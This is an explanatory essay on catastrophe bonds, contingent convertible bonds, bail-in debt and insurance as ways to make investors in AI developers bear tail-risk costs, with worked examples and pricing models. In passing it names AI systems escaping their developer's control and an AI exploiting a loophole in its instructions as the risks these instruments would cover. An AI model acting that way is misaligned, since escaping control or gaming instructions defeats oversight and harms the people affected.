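# Financial instruments that would make investors bear AI catastrophe risk

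## Why AI developers' investors escape most of the cost of a catastrophe

Some of the shares, bonds and other securities that companies sell to raise money are designed so that the holder loses money if a disaster happens. Insurers protect themselves with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money after a severe enough hurricane or earthquake. Banks issue contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares or are cancelled when the bank's capital runs low, and bail-in debt, which an authority can cancel when the bank fails. The owners of American nuclear plants belong to a pool in which every member pays after a large accident at any member's plant.

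Similar arrangements could cover the companies that build advanced AI for very large harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, a collapse of the power grid, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary insurance cannot absorb such losses and suggests alternatives, including catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer for the developers. The argument for these instruments starts with company law, which leaves most of the cost of a catastrophe with people who had no stake in the company.

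### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Someone who bought a share at that price can lose at most $83, whatever Anthropic does. This is because of limited liability, which means that shareholders don't have to cover debts the company can't pay. Courts make exceptions, mostly for small companies whose owners used them to commit fraud. The rule is sensible, since few people would buy a small stake in a large business run by strangers if it put their house at risk.

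Limited liability also means that a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A court can award any sum against it, but victims cannot collect more than the company is worth, so the prospect of being sued gives the owners no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

As an illustration, suppose a developer with no debt is worth $500 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year. The owners can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Other people bear the rest, which is at least $4.5 billion a year.

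Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk and cost $1 billion a year. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, well worth the cost. But it would save the owners only $0.25 billion a year, so a developer that served only its shareholders would turn it down.

By the same arithmetic, owners can profit from taking more risk. If skipping some tests would add $1 billion in profit and raise the year's risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.15%, expected harm would rise by $2.5 billion, but the owners would bear only $0.25 billion of that and come out $0.75 billion ahead. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. Real developers face roughly similar choices. Anthropic told prospective investors that it may delay or restrict a model that needs more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes'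 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Anthropic's directors would at least be free to pay for the $1 billion measure. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed to list its shares, the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. That duty may well influence decisions, but it does not move any of the $4.5 billion onto the shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing discusses catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs at great length as possible costs to Anthropic, without counting what its products could cost everyone else.

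This problem concerns tail risk, the risk of a rare event with very large losses. If the developer in the example caused $100 billion of harm, it could pay, at least on paper, and its owners would bear the full cost. They escape part of the cost only when the harm exceeds $500 billion, and the share they escape shrinks as the developer grows more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the developer in the example were worth that much, its owners' expected loss would rise to $1.75 billion a year, or 35% of the expected harm.

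A high share price gives shareholders more to lose, but it helps victims much less because it mostly reflects expected future profits. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. After a catastrophe, investors would probably no longer expect those profits, and victims could collect only from whatever cash, equipment and other assets remained.

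Victims would also have to share a bankrupt company's assets with its other creditors. Secured creditors, the lenders who hold specific assets as collateral, take the value of that collateral first. The costs of the bankruptcy and a few privileged claims, such as taxes, are paid next. Unsecured creditors follow, including ordinary bondholders, suppliers with unpaid bills and, under American law, people with claims for damages. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

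Suppose a failed developer has $60 billion of assets and owes $20 billion in secured loans, $30 billion in unsecured bonds and $5 trillion to its victims. The secured lenders are repaid in full. The bondholders and victims share the remaining $40 billion in proportion to their claims. Each group gets about 0.8 cents on the dollar, which is about $0.24 billion for the bondholders and $39.8 billion for the victims. Shareholders and bondholders lose nearly everything, yet more than 99% of the harm remains uncompensated, and a lender with good collateral had little reason to worry about the developer's safety.

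A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market would bear some of the wider cost, because it would also lose money on its other shares if $5 trillion of damage hit the economy. This gives the fund a reason to press for caution. But it would suffer those other losses even if it had never owned a share in the developer, so they give it no reason to pay less for the developer's shares.

### Who finances the developers in late 2026

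Those who finance an AI developer now range from its own staff to the general public. Anthropic has been listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. SpaceXAI has no listing of its own but belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed in June and which investors valued at about $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News.

OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026).

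Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points out that SpaceX already had a successful launch business before it invested heavily in AI. Its shareholders therefore have both businesses at stake, and victims of an AI accident might hope to be paid out of both. Whether they could be depends on which company in the group they can sue, because limited liability protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts just as it protects individual shareholders.

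Anthropic's filings give the most detailed account of who invests in an AI developer. Founders and staff of AI developers typically own shares, as do funds that invested before the listing. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led one of Anthropic's private rounds with Coatue, Capital Group and three other investors. The largest outside stakes belong to companies that also do business with Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Chip makers including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of shares at the time of the listing.

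If Anthropic became worthless, Amazon and Google would lose shares worth about $308 billion at the $83 price, but they invested only about $51 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $231 billion with them on computing over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. This is revenue rather than profit, so it can't be subtracted directly from the loss. Still, by the time of a catastrophe both companies might have earned back much of that investment. If Anthropic went bankrupt with years of those contracts still to run, the two companies could probably claim damages for the unpaid part, with the same priority as the victims.

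Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares. Its stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted them all. Until it converts them, Amazon is a lender for that part of its investment, and has a claim that ranks ahead of the shareholders'.

Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its Anthropic shares. The seven founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people elects the majority of the board. According to Anthropic's filing, neither the special share nor the trust's stock carries any right to profits. The founders can also own ordinary shares, but the investors with the most money at risk in a catastrophe have limited control over the decisions that would cause or prevent one.

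Bond buyers mostly finance AI indirectly, by lending to the companies that supply the developers. Convertible bonds, which the holder may swap for shares at a set price, have been especially popular. Advisor Perspectives reported that worldwide sales in 2026 had reached $147 billion, already above the previous full-year record. Nebius, which runs data centers for AI, sold convertible bonds that pay between 0% and 0.5% interest a year. The buyers hope the shares will rise. If the shares collapse, they are left with unsecured debt that pays almost no interest. Investors will evidently accept considerable AI risk for very little interest when they could make a large gain, but none of the instruments for catastrophe risk offers such a gain.

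### Why ordinary insurance does not close the gap

Insurance is the usual remedy for damage that a company could not cover on its own, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough of it. In the example above, fairly priced full insurance would cost $5 billion a year and spare the owners an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so they would buy it only if required to.

They could not buy such coverage today either. Most business policies were written before generative AI and cover damage from it by default because they do not mention it. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the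 Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers will decide whether to apply the approved exclusions as policies come up for renewal.

Insurers already have wording to exclude AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on insurers' public statements. One of the exclusions is a standard clause from Verisk, a firm that drafts policy language for much of the American insurance industry. The clause removes losses arising out of generative AI from general liability cover. The paper also found a small market of insurers who expressly cover particular failures, such as invented facts or a model whose accuracy decays. CSIS puts the top limits on these policies at $25–50 million per customer, and $50 million is only 0.001% of $5 trillion of harm.

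Most of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI, but the developers are underinsured too. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, and Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The harm in the worked example is more than 3,000 times as large as that settlement.

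Insurers are cautious about AI for reasons that better salesmanship would not remove. They normally base prices on past losses, but EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that reliable records for AI hardly exist and that the technology changes too fast for old ones to be much use. Insurers also cannot easily see how carefully a customer handles its models. Finally, insurance works by pooling losses that happen separately. By Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Anthropic has warned its investors that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

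Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insuring mid-sized losses. They think cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from this, but the outcome is plausible given how cyber insurance developed. The largest losses would still be almost entirely uninsured, since a $5 billion policy pays for only a thousandth of a $5 trillion loss.

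### Four questions to ask of any instrument

An instrument meant to shift the cost of a catastrophe has to take money from someone at some point, and the proposed instruments differ in how they do it.

The financial losses may fall on the developer's investors or on outsiders whom the developer pays to take the risk. If outsiders take the risk, shareholders bear only the yearly fee, which gives them a reason to be careful only if it rises and falls with the danger.

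If investors lose money as risk rises, for instance after a failed safety test or a near miss, the loss can push a developer to change course before any harm occurs. A loss after the harm can influence conduct only if people expect it and take it seriously beforehand.

Payment after a catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone set the money aside beforehand. Cash in a separate account will be available if the financial system still works. The value of a promise to pay depends on what the company that made it is worth by then.

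When a company's shares lose $100 billion in value, nobody receives that $100 billion. Canceling a bond does not pay anyone either. It removes one claim on the company, which helps victims only to the extent that the company has assets left to divide.

The table gives the answers for each instrument in its usual form. Designers could change some of them, above all the timing.

| Instrument | Who loses money | When | Set aside beforehand? | Who receives it |
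|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Shareholders | As the price falls | No | Nobody |
| Catastrophe bond | Bond buyers, usually outsiders | After a defined disaster | Yes, in full | The company or public body that bought the protection |
| Contingent convertible bond | Bondholders | While the company still operates | No, the company has the money and may have spent it | Nobody directly; the company owes less |
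| Bail-in debt | Creditors | When the company fails | No, as above | Nobody directly; fewer claims compete |
| Liability reserve | The developer, and so its shareholders | When it pays claims, though the cash is tied up earlier | Yes, up to the size of the reserve | Victims |
| Industry pool with payments after an accident | All member developers | After an accident at any member | No, members owe it | Victims |

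## Catastrophe bonds for AI risk

Insurers began using catastrophe bonds when they could not buy enough reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Demand for reinsurance rose after Hurricane Andrew, which cost insurers $15.5 billion in 1992 and led eight insurance companies to fail, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). From 1997 insurers also sold the bonds to hedge funds, pension funds and other large investors, who accepted the risk of losing money after a disaster in exchange for a high return in years without one.

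AI developers face a similar shortage of insurance, and two groups of researchers have worked out how developers could use the same kind of bond.

### How an ordinary catastrophe bond works

The Chicago Fed follows one bond from start to finish. Its sponsor, the party that pays for the protection, was American Family Mutual, a US insurer that in 2010 wanted protection against heavy losses from tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. Mariah Re issued the bonds. It was a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the money and pass on payments. Investors paid Mariah Re $100 million for the bonds, and it put the cash in a fund of US Treasury securities as collateral.

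American Family paid the vehicle a coupon of 6.25% of the principal, or $6.25 million a year. The bond buyers received this money plus whatever interest the collateral earned.

The trigger was an estimate of the whole insurance industry's losses from these storms. If covered losses passed $825 million, the vehicle would pay American Family one dollar for every further dollar of loss, up to $100 million. The buyers would lose their whole investment once losses reached $925 million. If losses stayed below $825 million for three years, the buyers would get all their money back.

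In April and May 2011, 983 tornadoes touched down in the United States. By the end of October, AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that calculated losses for American Family's catastrophe bond, had estimated them at $836.6 million, which meant the bond's buyers would lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later, AIR reclassified a Kansas storm as having hit a metropolitan area. Its method gave such areas more weight, so the estimate rose to $954.6 million. The buyers lost their entire $100 million, which went to American Family after it had paid for only about a year of protection.

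*Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) explains that the vehicle protects each side from the other's bankruptcy. American Family did not have to trust the investors to pay, and the investors' cash would have been safe if American Family had failed. But this protection depends on the collateral keeping its value. Some earlier deals had relied on the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the prices of those bonds collapsed when the bank failed in September 2008. Sponsors issued no new catastrophe bonds for about four months, until they had found safer arrangements. An AI bond would also need safe collateral, because an AI disaster could cause a financial crash, and collateral invested in shares might lose much of its value just when victims needed it.

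Holding the full payout in advance is expensive. An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds because it doesn't expect all its customers to claim at once. Braun and Kousky argue that this advantage becomes negligible for the rarest and largest losses, where a reinsurer also has to hold about a dollar of capital for each dollar of cover. Reinsurers' shareholders often want a higher return on that capital than bond buyers do, so the bond can be cheaper.

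Most sponsors are insurers or reinsurers, but New York's public transport authority, the MTA, is a closer precedent for an AI developer. It had trouble buying insurance after Hurricane Sandy damaged its network in 2012. The next year it sponsored a $200 million bond that would pay out if water rose high enough at certain tidal gauges, and it renewed the bond in 2017 and 2020. The MTA was protecting its own tunnels and tracks, though, while a developer would mostly need cover for harm to other people.

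The MTA also has no influence over storm surges, whereas an AI developer would have some control over whether the disaster happened. Moral hazard already worries bond buyers when a sponsor can affect only the size of the loss. Braun and Kousky warn that an insurer whose bond covers its own losses may become less careful about whom it insures and which claims it pays.

### A bond with a safety surcharge

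In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil (2026) propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds against disasters such as an AI-run cyberattack on the power grid. Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk and would probably benefit from a market that needed such estimates. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI.

The money would move much as it did for Mariah Re. Investors would put cash into a vehicle, the developer would pay them a coupon, and a defined AI disaster would release some or all of the cash. Reti and Weil discuss several triggers, including court judgments and measured events, and expect early bonds to combine them.

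Reti and Weil's main innovation is a coupon that combines a base rate with a surcharge that would rise and fall with the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices and controls, much as credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards body could build the index from the work of organizations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and admit outside auditors, which Reti and Weil consider a benefit in itself.

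The surcharge addresses a weakness of ordinary catastrophe bonds. Sponsors like these bonds partly because they fix the price of protection for several years, three on average. An AI developer with a fixed price could cut its safety testing the day after selling the bond and pay nothing extra until renewal, by which time it might have released several new generations of models.

Reti and Weil estimate the coupon from two numbers. One is the expected loss, the probability of a loss times its size, as a yearly share of the principal. They put it at 2%, which would fit a bond with a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing everything. The other is a risk multiple, which reflects how much investors want to be paid for each point of expected loss. They choose 4 to 6, because investors ask for more when a risk is new or hard to model. The calculation is:

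coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

This formula differs from the market's usual one, in which the risk multiple is the whole premium divided by the expected loss, and so already includes the expected loss. With an expected loss of 2%, a normal multiple of 4 to 6 would give a coupon of 8% to 12%. Reti and Weil's coupon of 10% to 14% corresponds to a normal multiple of 5 to 7, which is further above the historical range they cite, roughly 2 to 5, than their stated multiple of 4 to 6. The inputs are also guesses because, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out, bond investors lack past loss data for AI, just as insurers do.

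Reti and Weil estimate how much cover the industry could buy if five developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, were each willing to pay $10 million a year. The total, $50 million a year, would pay a 14% coupon on about $350 million of bonds, or a 10% coupon on $500 million. With the market's usual formula, the same money would support about $420 million to $625 million.

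These amounts are small for a catastrophe. Even $500 million is less than twice the ordinary insurance OpenAI alone reportedly has, and it would pay for only 0.01% of the harm in the earlier $5 trillion example. If the five developers shared one vehicle, as the calculation implies, an accident at one could use up the cover for the other four.

Reti and Weil call their estimate a lower bound. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required developers to carry a minimum amount of cover to be licensed.

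No developer could afford to cover the whole $5 trillion. The earlier example assumed a 0.1% chance each year, for which Reti and Weil's formula gives a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%. On $5 trillion of bonds, the developer would pay $25 billion to $35 billion a year. Investors would also have to put $5 trillion into Treasury securities and leave it there. That is more than 500 times the $9.4 billion that sponsors of catastrophe bonds raised in the first half of 2018, which was close to a record at the time, although the market has grown since.

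### A model of how investors would set the price

The surcharge uses an index to raise the price for careless developers. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that investors would do much the same without an index.

Their bond is meant to address the failures of present systems, such as an AI that exploits a loophole in its instructions or one that confidently states falsehoods where accuracy matters. They set aside the debate over existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Reti and Weil, by contrast, hope that their bond's incentives would make even human extinction less likely.

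In the model, a typical investor has one unit of money and two possible investments. A safe asset pays back r for certain, so r = 1.04 means 4% interest. The AI bond pays back R if no disaster occurs and nothing if one does. The question is how high R must be for the investor to accept the bond.

Z is the AI system's effect on the world, positive if beneficial and negative if harmful. The bond pays out if Z is at or below a negative threshold τ, and F(τ) is the probability the investor assigns to this. Nobody, including the developer, needs to know the true probability, because only the investor's belief affects the price.

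The model represents the investor's dislike of risk with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is the amount the investor ends up with and a is a positive number that is larger for more cautious investors. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and having nothing gives a utility of 0.

The safe asset therefore gives a utility of 1 − e^(−ar). The bond gives 1 − e^(−aR) with probability 1 − F(τ), and 0 otherwise. If the bond were the better deal, investors would move money into it, which would push up its price and push down its return. If it were the worse deal, the opposite would happen. The market settles where the two are equally good:

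1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − F(τ)) × (1 − e^(−aR))

Dividing both sides by 1 − F(τ), isolating e^(−aR) and taking logarithms gives the return that the bond must offer:

R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − F(τ))]

Suppose a = 1, the safe asset pays 4% and the investor sees a 2% chance of a payout. Then 1 − e^(−1.04) is about 0.6465. Dividing by 0.98 gives 0.6597, subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.3403, and R is about 1.078. The bond therefore has to pay 7.8%, which is 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset. An investor who did not mind risk would accept R = 1.04/0.98, or about 1.061, which is a return of 6.1%. So about 2.1 of the 3.8 points compensate the investor for the expected loss, and the other 1.7 for bearing the risk.

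The formula has no solution if F(τ) exceeds e^(−ar), which is about 35% in this case. Above that limit, no return, however large, would persuade the investor to buy, because the added utility would be too small to make up for the chance of losing everything.

The size of the premium depends heavily on a, which the model does not specify. Raising a from 1 to 2.3 increases R to about 1.139, almost 10 percentage points above the safe asset's return and close to the bottom of Reti and Weil's range. The model is therefore more useful for showing which way the price moves than for predicting its level.

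Papyshev and colleagues prove two propositions about those movements. They assume that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a spread that grows with a number s:

F(τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(τ − μ)/s))

Proposition 1 is that R falls as μ rises. If investors expect a developer's system to do more good and less harm, the developer can sell its bond at a lower return, because they think a payout is less likely.

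Proposition 2 is that the return investors require (R) rises with uncertainty about the system's effect (s) if and only if the threshold for disaster (τ) is below the expected effect (μ). In this normal case, uncertainty makes a disastrous result look more likely, so a developer can lower its costs by making the system easier to understand and disclosing more about it. If investors expected an effect worse than the threshold, more certainty would raise the return they require, since they would be surer of losing. The paper dismisses this case because the public would probably ban or boycott such a system.

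The table applies the propositions to the worked case, still with a = 1 and r = 1.04. It also shows a change to the bond itself.

| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −3.89 | 2% | 1.078 |
| Safer system | 0.70 | 1 | −3.89 | 1% | 1.059 |
| More predictable system | 0 | 0.85 | −3.89 | 1% | 1.059 |
| Same system, but only worse disasters count | 0 | 1 | −4.60 | 1% | 1.059 |

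The last row shows a problem with the proposal. Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer define the disaster that its bond covers, and they expect investors to demand a higher return if the definition is too vague or too narrow. They are probably right about vagueness, but in the model investors accept a lower return for a narrow definition because they lose their money less often. A developer could therefore save as much by covering fewer disasters, which would leave victims worse off, as by making its system safer. A regulator would probably have to set a minimum for what each bond covers.

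The model also includes investors who react to risk but no developer who decides how much to spend on reducing it. The paper concludes that markets can discourage reckless development, but its two propositions show only that recklessness would cost more if investors noticed it. Whether a developer would respond depends on how the saving compares with the cost of being careful. In the table, halving the risk saves 1.9 percentage points a year, or $1.9 million on a $100 million bond. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year, like the one in the earlier example, would pay for itself through the coupon only if the developer had more than $50 billion of bonds outstanding.

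Investors would also need a way to estimate μ and s. Papyshev and colleagues give this task to accredited auditors, whose ratings would let investors buy the bonds without understanding AI. But they say that auditors cannot predict unpredictable behavior and can only certify that a developer manages its risks well. A good rating would then mean that the developer followed good procedures, and the bond's price would reflect the real danger only to the extent that those procedures worked.

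### Why the market has not formed

Leung and colleagues found no catastrophe bonds for AI risk in their May 2026 survey, and they blamed the lack of a measurable trigger that both sides would accept. A shortage of sponsors could also be an obstacle, judging by the closest existing market, catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks and computer failures.

Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues, who attribute this to the cost of full collateral. According to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), the only cyber catastrophe bond issued in 2026 by early September was a renewal of Cumulus Re, which protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against cloud outages. Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, told Artemis that investors wanted more of these bonds than sponsors were offering. Ordinary reinsurance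 had become cheap, so insurers had little need for catastrophe bonds.

AI developers can't get cheap reinsurance, but companies that couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe have little reason to buy cover for one, which strengthens Reti and Weil's case for making the bonds compulsory.

Investors might also be less keen on AI bonds than on cyber bonds. Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, and most of the bonds held their value through the 2008 financial crisis. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. They suggest that a hedge fund could buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. That would work in a crash, but the fund would lose money on the bet while the shares kept rising, and it would want a higher coupon to compensate.

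Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not understand the bond. Trout and colleagues are skeptical of using bond prices to measure AI risk, because developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and somebody would still have to make a costly assessment before the sale.

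### How the bond shields existing shareholders

A catastrophe bond moves losses from a developer's backers to other investors, which is the main difficulty for anyone who wants the backers to bear the cost of a catastrophe. Specialist funds held almost three-quarters of all catastrophe bonds in 2020, according to Braun and Kousky. If an AI bond paid out, funds like these would lose their money, while the shareholders who had profited from the developer's risks would have paid only the coupon.

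A single developer's share of the Reti–Weil bond would be $100 million of cover at a 10% coupon. Without the bond, a developer worth $500 billion could pay a $100 million claim itself. If the chance of such a claim were 2% a year, its shareholders would bear an expected loss of $2 million a year, and halving the risk would save them $1 million a year. With the bond, they would pay $10 million a year and bondholders would pay the claim. If the coupon is fixed, halving the risk would save the shareholders nothing until the bond is renewed, so they would have less reason to be careful.

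Reti and Weil reply that the bonds can "incentivize safety, not just transfer risk", because the surcharge makes the coupon depend on the developer's conduct. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the expected loss fell from 2% to 1%, their formula would cut the coupon from 10% to 5% and save the shareholders $5 million a year. That is five times what the shareholders would have saved without the bond, because investors charge several dollars for each dollar of expected loss. Even if the index registered only a fifth of the improvement, the shareholders would have as much reason to be careful as they had without the bond.

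That is a better result than one might expect from a bond that protects shareholders. But the index has to respond to real danger, and a developer may find it cheaper to improve its score than its safety. The savings would also be small. Even if a perfect score reduced the coupon to zero, a developer worth $500 billion would save only $10 million a year, and Reti and Weil note that the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance.

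Papyshev and colleagues similarly reply that riskier developers would pay more for the bond, and they list the loss of the principal as a further incentive. The principal belongs to the bond buyers, however, so the risk of losing it gives them a reason to examine the developer before they buy. The loss would cost the developer nothing directly, but it would affect the developer later, when it needed a new bond and investors asked for a higher return or refused to buy.

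Alternatively, the bond could pay out only after the harm exceeded everything the developer was able to pay. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds mainly for their largest losses. Shareholders would still lose their whole investment in a catastrophe, and the developer would also have to pay a coupon that could rise with the danger. The bond would add to what victims received without reducing shareholders' losses, so no developer that served only its shareholders would pay for one voluntarily.

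The payout would also have to bypass the developer. An ordinary catastrophe bond pays its sponsor, and if the sponsor is bankrupt, its creditors might claim a share. Suppose a failed developer owed $30 billion to holders of its corporate bonds and $10 billion to victims, all unsecured. If all these creditors shared a $500 million payout in proportion to what they were owed, the corporate bondholders would get $375 million. Papyshev and colleagues avoid this by having the catastrophe bond compensate victims directly from the money in escrow.

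### Why not use the developer's own money?

A developer could instead self-insure by putting $100 million of its own money in a separate account. Victims would be just as sure of payment, and the developer would not have to pay outside investors several times the expected loss. Papyshev and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, because their bond does not spread risk across many developers as insurance would.

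They answer that pooling does little for rare and severe failures, so the bond loses little by not pooling. They add that a fully collateralized bond guarantees compensation exactly when an insurer might go bankrupt. That guarantee is a good reason to prefer the bond to an insurance policy, and it fits Braun and Kousky's point about the rarest losses. It is a weaker reply to the self-insurance objection, because money in a protected account is just as safe from an insurer's bankruptcy.

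The better argument for the bond is that the developer might have more profitable uses for its cash. Suppose its investors expect a 20% annual return and the account earns 4% in Treasury securities. Keeping $100 million there costs $16 million a year in forgone returns, plus an expected loss of $2 million, or $18 million in total. Reti and Weil's bond would cost $10 million to $14 million. A developer that could borrow at 8% would pay only $6 million a year to insure itself. On these assumptions, the bond becomes cheaper once the developer's cost of capital exceeds about 12% to 16% a year, which is plausible for a fast-growing company that is short of cash but less so for Google.

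The bond is cheaper for the developer but may be worse for safety, because a disaster that used up the account would cost shareholders $100 million of their company's money, while the bond would shift that loss to investors who had no say in how the developer was run.

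## Debt that is written off or turned into shares

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted a bank's lenders, rather than taxpayers, to pay when the bank got into trouble. Banks now sell contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) and bail-in debt for this purpose. Buyers of both lend money to the bank itself, so an AI developer that sold such debt would put losses on its own lenders, which a catastrophe bond does not do.

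Nobody appears to have published a design for an AI developer's CoCo or bail-in bond. The AI examples below adapt models that economists built for banks.

### How CoCos and bail-in debt work in banks

A CoCo begins as a bond that pays interest. If a defined trigger occurs while the issuing bank is still operating, the bondholders lose the right to get their money back and, depending on the contract, receive either shares or nothing. Holders of ordinary convertible bonds, such as those Nebius has sold, choose whether to convert.

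The usual automatic trigger is a fall in the bank's capital ratio below a set level. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for shareholders if it sold its assets and paid its debts, and regulators divide it by the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, capital of 10, and CoCos of 2 that convert if the ratio falls below 7%. A loss of 3.5 cuts its capital to 6.5. The CoCos convert, the bank no longer owes the 2, and its capital rises to 8.5. The bank receives no new money, because it got the 2 when it sold the bonds and has probably lent it out since.

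*The credibility of bail-in* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026) sets out the order in which a bank's investors are supposed to lose money: shareholders first, then holders of CoCos, then holders of bail-in debt, then ordinary senior bondholders. Bail-in debt has no automatic trigger. An authority decides that the bank has failed, takes charge of it, and cancels the debt or turns it into shares, so the bank can carry on with less debt and new owners. The largest banks typically need capital and bail-in debt worth 16–20% of their risk-weighted assets.

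Some bail-in bonds rank behind other debt under their contract terms. Large banking groups often get the same result by selling the bonds through a holding company that owns the deposit-taking bank. The bondholders have a claim only on the holding company, which gets money from the bank only after the bank has paid its own creditors.

Banks sold more than $714 billion of CoCos between 2009 and 2022 (Choi and Zhang, 2025, *Creditors, Shareholders, and Losers In Between*). They sold them largely because regulators count CoCos toward the capital that banks must hold. AI developers have no such requirement, so they would need another reason to sell CoCos.

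### Ratios, regulators and market prices as triggers

Most CoCos held today have a ratio trigger, usually set at 5.125% or 7%, and also let the regulator impose losses if it judges that the bank is close to failing. The ratio is clear but slow, because it comes from accounts that the bank draws up only periodically. A ratio trigger would be nearly useless for an AI developer, because failing a safety test doesn't change the developer's accounts. A safety measurement could replace the ratio, but it would have its own problems.

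A regulator can act on information that is not in the accounts, but it may hesitate because triggering the write-off or conversion would signal to everyone that the company is in trouble. Lawmakers would first have to decide which authority had this power over AI developers.

The economist Mark Flannery originally proposed bonds that would convert automatically into shares when the market value of a bank's capital, which can change within minutes, fell below a set level. Holders would receive shares at the current price, so they would get roughly what they were owed. In a later review of the research, *Contingent Capital Instruments for Large Financial Institutions* (2014), Flannery described the purpose as replacing supervisors' discretion with rules about when a bank needs new capital.

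Hart and Zingales (2011), in *A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions*, see three weaknesses in Flannery's plan. It is lenient toward managers, because conversion frees them from a debt that would otherwise have disciplined them. Managers might talk down their company's share price to get rid of the debt. The price could also fall merely because traders expected a conversion to dilute the shares, and that fall would then trigger the conversion.

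Hart and Zingales's alternative uses the price of credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. If it costs $1 million a year to insure $100 million of a bank's debt, the price is 1%, or 100 basis points. They chose this price over the share price because shares also reflect how much the company might gain. When a company's prospects are very uncertain, a large possible gain can keep the share price high while the risk of failure grows. This describes AI developers fairly well, because a more capable model could be more dangerous and still raise the share price.

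Their mechanism resembles a margin call, in which a broker asks an investor who has bought shares with borrowed money to put up more cash after the shares fall. It has several steps:

1. The bank must have a layer of long-term debt that ranks behind its deposits and other essential obligations. Traders buy and sell insurance on this debt.
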